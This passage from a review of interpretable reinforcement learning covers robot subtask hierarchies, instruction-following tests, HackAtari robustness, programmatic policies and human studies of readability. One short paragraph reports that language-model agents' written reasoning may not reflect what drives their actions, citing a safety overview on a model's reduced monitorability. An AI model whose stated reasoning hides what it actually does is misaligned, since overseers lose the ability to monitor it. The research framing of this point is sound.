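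Correcting a phrase also tests whether it affects the movement. When the person changes only the words, the arm moves differently and completes the task, so the phrase must influence the movement. This is the best case for agreement between words and action, because each training phrase described the movement itself. But a reader learns very little from "move arm forward" about why the arm is moving.

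Hi Robot (Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, produces more informative subtasks. A vision-language model takes the user's request and the camera images and generates a command such as "pick up one slice of bread", which a separate motor policy carries out. The vision-language model generates a new command about once a second and whenever the user speaks, so a user can interrupt with "that's not trash" and change what the robot does next.

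In tests that included clearing tables and making sandwiches, Hi Robot's instruction accuracy was over 40% higher than when GPT-4o wrote the commands. People judged this accuracy by whether each command suited the request and the scene. A robot could score well on this measure and still carry out the commands badly, so the researchers also measured progress on the task.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) uses one network to write each subtask and then produce the movements to carry it out. It cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. When the researchers compared several ways of supplying the subtasks, the full system did best, even better than when a human expert chose them. The second-best version had learned to predict subtasks in training but didn't write any while working, so part of the benefit seems to come from what the network learned by predicting them.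 This is a reason for caution about reading the subtasks as explanations, because a network that can work without writing a subtask may not rely much on the one it has written.

### Does the robot do what the sentence describes?

A direct test of whether a robot follows instructions is to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. Suppose a cup and a sponge are on a table, and the robot picks up the cup nine times out of ten when told to. If it picks up the cup just as often when told to pick up the sponge, the instruction makes no difference. An ordinary success rate won't reveal this if every test scene comes with the same instruction as in training, because the robot can then choose the right movement from the image alone.

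*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tested several vision-language-action models on altered versions of a standard set of simulated tasks. The models were very sensitive to changes in the camera angle and the robot's starting position, but largely insensitive to changes in the instruction. Further experiments indicated that they tended to ignore the instruction completely. The instructions came from the benchmark, not from an upper level that wrote subtasks. But a motor policy in a hierarchy also receives its subtask as text alongside an image, so it could learn to ignore the text in the same way, although RT-H shows that this isn't inevitable.

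*Do What You Say* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the plans that robot models write before acting with the movements that follow. It reports that the movements can miss the planned outcome even when the plan is correct, especially in unfamiliar situations. It proposes generating several possible movements, simulating the result of each, and having a vision-language model pick the one that best fits the plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combine several behaviours. It also makes the written plan a better guide to what the robot will do, as long as the simulation is accurate and the vision-language model judges the results correctly.

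Even a robot that tries to follow its sentence may fail without the log showing it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. "Pick up the cup" correctly describes the attempt, and a system that doesn't check the grasp could move on to "wash the cup" with an empty gripper. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, but the sentence is the same in each case. Gao and colleagues illustrate a task record that lists attempted and confirmed grasps separately. A reader would need that distinction to know which subtasks the robot had completed.

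The written reasoning of agents built on language models raises the same question, because it may not reflect what determines their actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) reported lower monitorability for that model, meaning its reasoning was less useful for detecting what it was doing.

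## What do these methods cost in performance, and do they make agents more robust?

Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that nobody should assume a readable design will perform worse. They find no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although they accept that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy.

### Tables of facts and raw images

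Rudin and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of past strokes, means something by itself. Most algorithms predict about equally well from such data. COMPAS, a secret formula that influences parole and bail decisions in the United States, can require more than 130 variables, yet it doesn't seem to predict reoffending any better than a decision tree with only a couple of variables. This may be because many problems have many nearly optimal models, so some are likely to be simple. Rudin and colleagues add that people who can read a model notice and fix faults in the data, which makes the next version more accurate.

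They agree that neural networks currently have an advantage on images, and claim only that an interpretable network can match an ordinary one. One of their examples is Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck, which lost accuracy on birds but not on x-rays.

All of this evidence concerns single predictions, whereas an agent's mistakes affect what it faces next. Converting a trained pixel agent into a readable form has sometimes greatly reduced its performance. In *Breakout*, the extracted state machine scored much lower than the network, and the version with clusters played no better than chance. But a SCoBot that received a list of objects from the start played *Pong* about as well as a pixel agent. The loss in performance seems to depend largely on whether someone can supply readable inputs.

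### Agents that fail when a game gets easier

A good score in the training game doesn't show that an agent will cope when that game changes. Earlier researchers tested this by making games harder, so a lower score could reflect the extra difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* mostly makes games easier instead. Its software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. One version of *Kangaroo* has no monkeys or coconuts, and in one version of *Freeway*, a game about crossing a road, all the cars stand still.

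The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari edits the console's memory during play. In *Pong*, for example, the researchers found the byte that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value, and the opponent stops moving. (A newer package, *JAXtari* (2026), instead reimplements Atari-style games in code that researchers can edit directly.)

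The study took pixel agents trained on 200 million frames of the ordinary games with several algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, and tested them on the variations without further training. Every kind of agent did significantly worse overall. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, still averaged above the human reference.

For comparison, about 130 people recruited online each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the ordinary version for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People scored higher on the variation than on the ordinary version in 13 of 15 games, in most of them by a lot. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist* and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had changed. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the same 15 games, and the other pixel agents did even worse.

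These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers picked variations on which most agents had already failed and on which they expected people to do well. People also played the variation last and, unlike the agents, could keep learning during the test. But practice can't explain why the agents got worse at games with fewer dangers.

### Do object inputs remove shortcuts?

The researchers conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, like the *Pong* agents that followed the opponent's paddle. A pixel agent could also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar, even if its strategy is sensible. The tests on agents with object inputs help distinguish between these explanations.

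As expected, changes of colour had very little effect on the object-based agents. SCoBots lost the least performance of any agent, about 20% overall, and the versions with decision trees lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works caused large drops for all the object-based agents. Unfamiliar pixels therefore can't be the only reason agents fail when a game changes, because an agent with a perfect list of objects can still learn to rely on a car's usual speed or an enemy's usual path.

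How the list describes the objects also matters. Derstroff and colleagues found that, on HackAtari variations, a transformer given coordinates relative to the player was more robust than one given screen coordinates.

### Were the programs better, or just slower?

Several papers reported that policies written as short programs carry over to new situations better than neural networks. In the racing simulator TORCS, the programs from *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the networks crashed. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that its programs crashed significantly less often than a network on new tracks, but that there was still much room for improvement.

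Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined these two papers and two others. They suspected that the programs survived the sharper turns because they drove more slowly. To test this, they changed the networks' reward, which is

$$r = \beta\, v\cos\theta - |v\sin\theta| - v\,|d|$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the car's distance from the middle of the track. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$. With that value, a car pointing straight ahead at speed 50 with $d = 0.6$ gets a reward of 50 − 30 = 20, and doubling the speed raises it to 40. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward is 25 − 30 = −5, and doubling the speed lowers it to −10. Slowing down therefore increases the reward unless the car is near the middle.

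Setting $\beta = 0.5$ made the networks more cautious. They took 1:17 on the easier training track instead of 0:54, which made them slower than the program at 1:01, but the networks that learned to complete their training track became more robust. Of the 13 that learned the easier track, 10 finished one new track and 9 finished the other. All four that learned the harder track finished both of its test tracks. Training was still unreliable, as 17 of the 30 networks trained on the easier track and 11 of the 15 trained on the harder one never learned to complete a lap.

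The second test used Karel, a small grid world in which a robot moves around and handles markers. Programs in Karel's language can check only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks compared with them received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network on the neighbouring cells plus the robot's last action, because a robot halfway up a staircase observes the same cells whether it is climbing or descending. The table gives average returns on the small training grids and then on a 100-by-100 grid.

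| Policy | Stairs | Maze | TopOff | Four corners | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1.00; 1.00 | 1.00; 1.00 | 0.81; 0.21 | 0.45; 0.45 | 0.45; 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 1.00; 0.00 | 1.00; 0.00 | 0.32; 0.01 | 0.29; 0.00 | 0.90; 0.00 |
| Recurrent network, nearby cells | 0.13; 0.00 | 1.00; 0.04 | 0.63; 0.15 | 0.36; 0.37 | 0.32; 0.02 |
| Simple network, nearby cells and last action | 1.00; 1.00 | 1.00; 1.00 | 1.00; 1.00 | 1.00; 1.00 | 0.59; 0.04 |

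The simple network matched or beat the program on every large grid. An agent that observes only nearby cells can learn a strategy such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. The recurrent network's results show that restricting the inputs isn't enough if the network is hard to train.

In the third test, a car had to leave a parking space tighter than those in training. On average, the networks succeeded in 18% of attempts and the programs in 16%. However, two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions, which none of the 15 networks did.

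Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on problems that need a data structure such as a queue. They tested this on mazes with few walls, where following a wall doesn't work. A program search guided by a language model produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that uses a queue, and it solved both small and large mazes. A recurrent network averaged about 0.1 out of 1 even on the small ones. However, the program search was run only once, and the algorithm presumably appeared many times in the language model's training data. The program also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

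The earlier experiments suggest that a restrictive language can keep a policy simple without anyone having to work out which inputs to remove or how strongly the reward should encourage caution. They don't show that programs are inherently better at coping with change.

### Where the gains from hierarchy come from

Hierarchical agents often solve tasks that ordinary agents can't. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze or push blocks. Ordinary agents made almost no progress. In the main hierarchical agent, the upper level sets a target position every ten steps and the lower level moves the legs.

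One possible explanation is that target positions are easier to learn about than joint movements. To test this, the researchers trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent chose only joint movements, but 30% of its training examples came from the hierarchical agent's experience. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze. To do so, it also had to add up the actual rewards over three steps before using its own estimate of the rest. That adjustment had not been enough without the hierarchical agent's examples.

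The hierarchy therefore helped mainly through the experience it collected. A robot that moves its joints at random mostly twitches on the spot, while one that heads for a random position for ten steps gets somewhere new. Nachum and colleagues built two simpler agents that explore in a similar way. One switches at random between a network trained to maximize the reward and a network trained to walk to random positions, and the other switches at random among five networks all trained to maximize the reward. Each agent matched the hierarchical one on three of the four tasks.

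Using separate networks for separate jobs also helped consistently, which fits the strong results of NEXUS's separate skill networks. Nachum and colleagues caution that they tested only a few designs and didn't test whether skills transfer to new tasks. Their target positions were coordinates rather than named subtasks. Still, if better exploration can give an ordinary agent the same return, a designer may need to justify a hierarchy by its readability.

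### What an agent loses by finishing each subtask

A hierarchy can also rule out the best policy. In his 2000 paper on MAXQ, a method for dividing tasks into subtasks, Thomas Dietterich distinguished two kinds of optimality. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it has the highest return of any policy that fits the hierarchy. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's goal, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

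Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a charger. The east door is 2 steps away, with 8 more steps to the charger. The west door is 4 steps away, with 3 more to the charger. If the robot learns the `leave_room` subtask separately from the rest of the trip, it takes the nearest door, and the trip takes 10 steps. This policy is recursively optimal. The hierarchically optimal policy uses the west door and takes 7 steps. If the designer had provided only a subtask called `leave_by_east_door`, every policy within the hierarchy would take at least 10 steps.

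The slower version of `leave_room` is easier to read and reuse because it means "take the nearest door" wherever the robot is going next. The meaning of the faster version depends on the rest of the task.

An agent can lose time by always finishing each subtask, even when its policy for every subtask is optimal. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) shows this in a grid with two corridors around an obstacle. The left route to the goal takes 12 steps and the right takes 14. Each route has one cell near the start that moves the agent forward half the time, by 2 cells on the left and 8 on the right. The meta-policy always chooses a subgoal exactly 5 steps away.

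On the left, the agent's first subgoal is just past the special cell. If the cell throws the agent too far, the agent walks back to finish the subtask, so it takes 12 steps either way. An agent that reconsiders its subgoal at every step would keep going and finish in 10. The cell throws the agent too far half the time, so the agent that reconsiders averages 11 steps.

On the right, an agent that reconsiders can do better still. It reaches the special cell in 1 step. If nothing happens, it tries again by stepping off and back on, which takes 2 steps. It fails once on average and needs 5 more steps after the throw, so it takes an average of 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps. An agent that has to finish each subgoal would walk back down the corridor after the throw and always take 14 steps.

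| Route chosen by the meta-policy | Finishes each subgoal | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Left, best for an agent that finishes | 12 | 11 |
| Right, best for an agent that reconsiders | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first meta-policy reconsider saves 1 step, and retraining it to act this way saves another 3. Liu and Jing prove that, in a two-level hierarchy, a meta-policy that is optimal when it finishes each subtask never does worse on average by reconsidering at every step. This can fail in deeper hierarchies because the intermediate levels may have different rewards.

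They also tested the idea with option-critic, in a grid of four rooms where some moves slip in a random direction. With eight options and a slip probability of one third, agents that finished their options took 28.9 steps on average. The same agents took 23.4 steps when they reconsidered their option at every step, and agents trained to reconsider took 16.8. But these last agents still finished each option while collecting experience in training. Agents that reconsidered from the start of training did worse, which fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that long actions help exploration.

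The gain in speed can make the agent harder to interpret. In the grid with two corridors, the 8-step agent first picks a subgoal halfway up the right-hand corridor. If the throw fails, it picks a subgoal further up, takes one step, and then picks a subgoal back near the start. It reaches none of these subgoals. The agent is stepping on and off the special cell until it gets thrown, but a log of its subgoals would look like indecision.

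### Rules as a head start

Mohan et al. describe building structure into learning as a promising way to reduce how much experience an agent needs. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) does this with rules learned in small versions of a task. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up the key that matches a door's colour, open the door and reach a goal. One rule is to pick up a key if it matches the door and the agent isn't carrying anything. Other researchers had learned the rules on a 5-by-5 grid with one key, and Veronese and colleagues used them to train agents on larger grids with more keys.

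The rules affect training in two ways. When the agent explores, an action that the rules suggest gets a weight of 0.8 and every other action gets 0.2. With five actions and one suggestion, the agent picks the suggested action half the time instead of a fifth of the time. When the agent uses its learned Q-values, it first multiplies each by

$$1 + \varepsilon\, w_a$$

where $w_a$ is the weight of action $a$ and $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate, which falls from 1 to 0.3 during training. Suppose the Q-value is 0.50 for picking up the key and 0.60 for moving forward. At the start these become 0.90 and 0.72, so the agent picks up the key. At the end they are 0.62 and 0.64, so it moves forward. The rules lose influence as the network learns. (The multiplication would penalise suggested actions with negative Q-values, but these tasks have no negative rewards.)

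On an 8-by-8 grid with one key, the rules made little difference. With two or four keys, the agent with rules earned more than twice the return of an ordinary DQN agent. On a 16-by-16 grid with one or two keys, the agent with rules was the only one to achieve an acceptable return. With four keys, every agent did badly. Checking the rules added 5% or less to the training time. Trusting the rules almost completely made results worse, because they came from a simpler task.

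These results show that imperfect rules can help, but the rules may save less experience than reported. The comparison doesn't count the experience used to learn the rules, and people supplied the predicates and the mapping from the grid to them. The researchers also tuned the ordinary agent on the easier tasks, then kept its settings for the harder ones.

### Who received what

In many of the comparisons between readable and ordinary agents, the readable agents had extra help. The table lists five of these comparisons, each with the nearest available test in which the help was more equal.

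| Comparison | Extra help for the readable side | A more equal test |
|---|---|---|
| SCoBots against pixel agents | Exact object lists and hand-written relations | Neural agents with object lists also cope with new colours, but not with most new game rules |
| Derstroff and colleagues' relative-coordinate agent against a pixel agent | Exact positions and velocities, and an anchor chosen by a person | The same network with the same objects in screen coordinates scores below the pixel agent |
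| Karel programs against a network with the whole grid | A language that leaves out distant cells | A simple network with the nearby cells and its last action does at least as well on large grids |
| NEXUS against ordinary agents | Named skills with their own rewards, and rules in two versions | Ordinary agents with the same skill rewards still do worse |
| DQN with rules against ordinary DQN | Rules and predicates | DQN with extra rewards for progress through the task's stages also does worse |

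When both sides received the same help, the readable methods lost their advantage in Karel but kept it in the last two rows of the table. In the second row, clean object data alone gave no advantage.

In all five comparisons, the readable agent also received its inputs without errors. A fairer test for a robot would give both agents the same camera and object detector, including the detector's mistakes. The NEXUS experiments came closest to this in a separate test with artificial detection errors.

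## Do people understand these agents better?

A paper that calls an agent interpretable may mean that the model is small, that a person can work out its next action by hand, or that it helps someone do a job, such as predicting a car's next move, finding a fault or deciding when to take over. A model can be interpretable in one sense but not another. The two-question tree over `z17` and `z3` is tiny and anyone can work through it by hand, but it wouldn't help an engineer find out why a submarine sank. The SCoBots' tree did help with a job, because it showed Delfosse and colleagues that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. But they were experts who had built the agent, so their success doesn't show how well other people would do.

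### Two measures on one tree

The cheapest measures count parts of the model. Here is a made-up policy for *Seaquest*:

```
if oxygen < 0.2:            UP
elif enemy_distance < 40:   FIRE
elif diver_below:           DOWN
else:                       RIGHT
```

The tree's *size* is its number of nodes, which is 7 here (three questions and four actions). Its *path length* is the number of questions a reader has to answer to reach one decision, which depends on what happens in play. Suppose oxygen is low in 10% of steps, an enemy is close in another 30%, and the remaining 60% reach the third question. The average path length is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5.

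Suppose the designer replaces `UP` with a subtree that avoids sharks on the way to the surface, with seven questions arranged in three levels. The tree grows from 7 nodes to 21, but the average path length only rises from 2.5 to 2.8, because the submarine is rarely short of oxygen. Checking a single decision therefore takes only slightly more reading on average, but learning everything the agent might do takes three times as much.

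Neither count works well for comparing different kinds of model. A linear policy for MountainCar, a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, computes three scores from the car's position and velocity and picks the action with the highest. That takes 6 multiplications, 6 additions or subtractions and 2 comparisons per decision. It isn't clear whether a multiplication is as hard as a question in a tree, or five times as hard. Emunds and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rules with rules. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues complained that reinforcement learning had no tools for comparing different kinds of model, such as a tree and a program.

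### Timing a computer instead of a person

The next year, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues proposed such a tool in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies of four kinds: linear formulas, decision trees, *oblique* trees (which test weighted sums of several inputs) and small neural networks. They then rewrote these policies as plain Python programs with every operation written out in sequence, a step they call *unfolding*. The linear policy above is one of their examples.

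Two measurements are used in place of human readers. The time the program takes per decision represents the work of calculating one action by hand, and its size in bytes represents the work of reading the whole policy. Unfolding matters because ordinary software computes an entire network layer at once, so the measured time depends heavily on the software. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same score even when one had many more parameters than another.

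Trees were easier to read than networks when readability was measured by time, but a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when it was measured by bytes. No kind of policy offered the best compromise between readability and return in every game. A small network was best in Lunar Lander, and a tree was best in *Pong*. In *Seaquest*, where the object list contained 180 numbers, none of the simpler policies scored high enough to count as solving the game.

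Kohler and colleagues give only weak evidence that their measures reflect how well people understand a policy. They say the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but the studies they cite tested classifiers rather than agents. Those studies found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The time measure agrees with this finding, while the byte measure sometimes disagrees. The researchers count the disagreement as support too, because it fits Lipton's remark that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a deep tree, so almost any result would have supported their measures. The study had no human participants. A better test would give people the same policies and check whether their times and errors track the computer's measurements.

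Both measures also leave out what the inputs mean. Renaming `oxygen` to `z17` in the tree above would even improve its size score, because the program would be three bytes shorter.

### Working out the answer by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as more interpretable and usable than the network, and they finished faster with both (p < 0.0001 for all differences).

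The researchers had made the network easier by simplifying its weights and removing its nonlinear steps. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. However, the paper reports ratings and times but not accuracy, so we can't tell whether people's faster answers were also correct.

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced trees that end in short formulas, so they can output a smooth acceleration or steering angle. It ranked the trees by how few inputs each formula used and left a user study for later. The extended paper, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), reports that study.

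Its 34 participants calculated the outputs of a tree, of a tree's rules written as a paragraph, and of a neural network. The paper's tree for Lunar Lander illustrates this kind of calculation. One branch sets the main engine's output to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, so an angle of 0.1 gives 0.41. In the study itself, each model controlled a car in three situations, and participants calculated the car's acceleration and lane change in each, for a maximum score of 6.

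People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 for each). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly.

Two other predictions failed. Practice didn't help people more with the tree than with the network, and participants were quickest and most accurate on their first attempt. The researchers suggest that people got tired or that the first questions were easier. A picture of the traffic didn't make the models significantly easier to interpret, and people were slightly less accurate with it. These null results are uncertain because the 34 people were divided among four versions of the survey. If the groups were about equal, each had eight or nine people, too few to detect a modest effect.

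Both studies gave participants every input and every parameter, so the task was mostly arithmetic, and it makes sense that a picture of the road didn't help. The results are good evidence that people can simulate small trees more easily than networks, as you would expect from the trees' short path lengths. But a participant could get all six answers right without noticing that the car drives too close to the one in front.

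### Preferring the text, predicting better with the tree

A larger study, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), used a task closer to watching a real car. Each of its 231 participants saw a simulated car on a highway and received one explanation of its policy: a decision tree, a text generated from a template, a tidier text in simpler language, or a short program. All four explanations came from the same policy. Participants predicted the car's actions before and after seeing the explanation, and stated their confidence.

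*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) appears to describe the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. It reports that each prediction followed an eight-second video and had five possible answers, including "none of the above".

People rated the text explanations as significantly more usable than the tree, but the tree was significantly more useful for predicting what the car would do. Perhaps text feels easy because it reads like ordinary language, while a tree makes it easier to find the one branch that applies. A designer who chose the format by usability ratings would have picked the one that was less useful for prediction.

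The driving study with 34 people found no such gap between tree and paragraph, but it was much smaller, and its participants received exact numbers instead of judging the situation from a video. Tambwekar and Gombolay also found that how people perceived or used the explanation could depend on their experience with computer science and on whether an introductory video showed the car crashing or reaching the finish, even though the same policy drove the car in both videos. Gombolay also co-wrote the study by Silva and colleagues, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

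People can also understand one kind of explanation better without strongly preferring it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared summaries of how several agents coordinate their tasks with flowchart-like graphs, one per agent, which left readers to work out the coordination themselves. The 20 participants answered questions better with the summaries, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for them, even though they had learned their scores before giving the ratings. The paper suggests that people may have liked the graphs because they were used to flowcharts.

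These summaries explain agents and are not themselves readable policies, but the lesson about ratings applies to both. If people can prefer the less helpful format, or barely notice the more helpful one, their ratings can't replace a test of what they can do.

### Correcting a wrong idea about a car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) studies a task closer to practical use. Participants watched videos of a car behaving in unusual ways. One group then read an explanation built from concepts, and the other read that "the car learned to drive from human expert demonstrations". Both groups rated how much they agreed with a mistaken account of the car's behaviour. The paper concludes that the explanations improved people's understanding.

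However, the control sentence doesn't describe the particular situation, so this comparison can't show that concepts work better than another specific explanation. A person can also reject a wrong explanation without having a correct one. Asking people what the car will do next time, or whether a passenger should take over, would be more informative.

Two newer papers show how easily a study can fail to test whether people understand the agent. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distil Atari agents into trees and formulas, then ask people to infer the agent's action from them. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes its human study in almost the same words, so it may be the same study. The inputs to the trees in *ReShap* are 16 unnamed features from an image network. A participant who answers correctly has shown that the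 tree is simulatable, but may not know what the agent responded to in the game.

People can also predict an agent's actions without understanding them. One of the *ReShap* agents took the same action throughout its recorded games of *Ms. Pac-Man*, so anyone could predict it perfectly after a few seconds without learning why it chose that action.

Participants in the same study also watch paired clips of the original and distilled policies, then rate how much they trust the agents. These ratings mainly measure how well each agent seems to play. People should trust a readable policy less if it plays badly, and losing trust is a good result if reading the policy reveals a dangerous fault.

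Editing an agent's program would be a harder test of understanding, because a useful edit requires finding the right line and predicting what the change will do. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that people can explain and edit the programs its method extracts. An experiment could give an agent with a known fault to people who hadn't built it, and count how many repaired it.

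### How often do people take part?

There seems to be no reliable count of how many papers test readable agents with people. Saulières lists 88 works with interpretable policies, but his table sorts them by the form of the policy and doesn't show how they were evaluated. Decision trees are the most common form, with 27 works, ahead of hierarchical policies.

The user studies mostly test trees and the rules or text derived from them. There is much less evidence of this kind for hierarchical agents. The SDRL and NEXUS experiments, for example, didn't test human readers. The closest result is from RT-H, where people used the robot's written phrases to correct it. But that experiment measured the robot's success, not whether people could tell from the phrases alone when it was about to fail.

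Human studies are scarce partly because they are hard to run. Kohler and colleagues mention the time, variety of participants and ethical requirements involved. Each result also applies only to a particular group of users and task, so a new application may need a new study.

### Does a policy need a human reader?

Some researchers want small policies mainly so that a computer can verify them, as Bastani and colleagues did with extracted trees. Such a policy doesn't need to be clear to a person. The extended driving paper argues that experts can still verify trees that are too large for ordinary users to interpret. It also says that checking the robustness of one of its trees takes time proportional to the tree's size, while the same problem for neural networks is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

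Kohler and colleagues give an example for Lunar Lander. A solver searches for any state in which the lander is close to the ground and the policy pushes it further down. If the solver proves that there is none, the policy is safe in that respect. They ran 500 random queries per environment on small networks and looked at those where the solver proved that no such state existed. The proofs took much longer for networks that scored as less readable by time or bytes. Stand-in measures therefore seem adequate for predicting the work of verification, at least within one kind of model. (They left out trees because the solvers for trees use different software, so the times wouldn't be comparable.)

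But a solver can check only the queries it is given. Kohler and colleagues used random queries because designing a set that covers all the risks is an open problem. In *Pong*, the idea of hiding the opponent came from reading the SCoBots' tree.

Human readers may notice a strange rule that nobody thought to test for, but they can't check every state. Even for the small tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for toy *Pong*, finding the starting positions from which it lost required a solver. Whether an agent's properties can be proved and whether people can predict its behavior therefore need separate tests, and a small model can pass one and fail the other.
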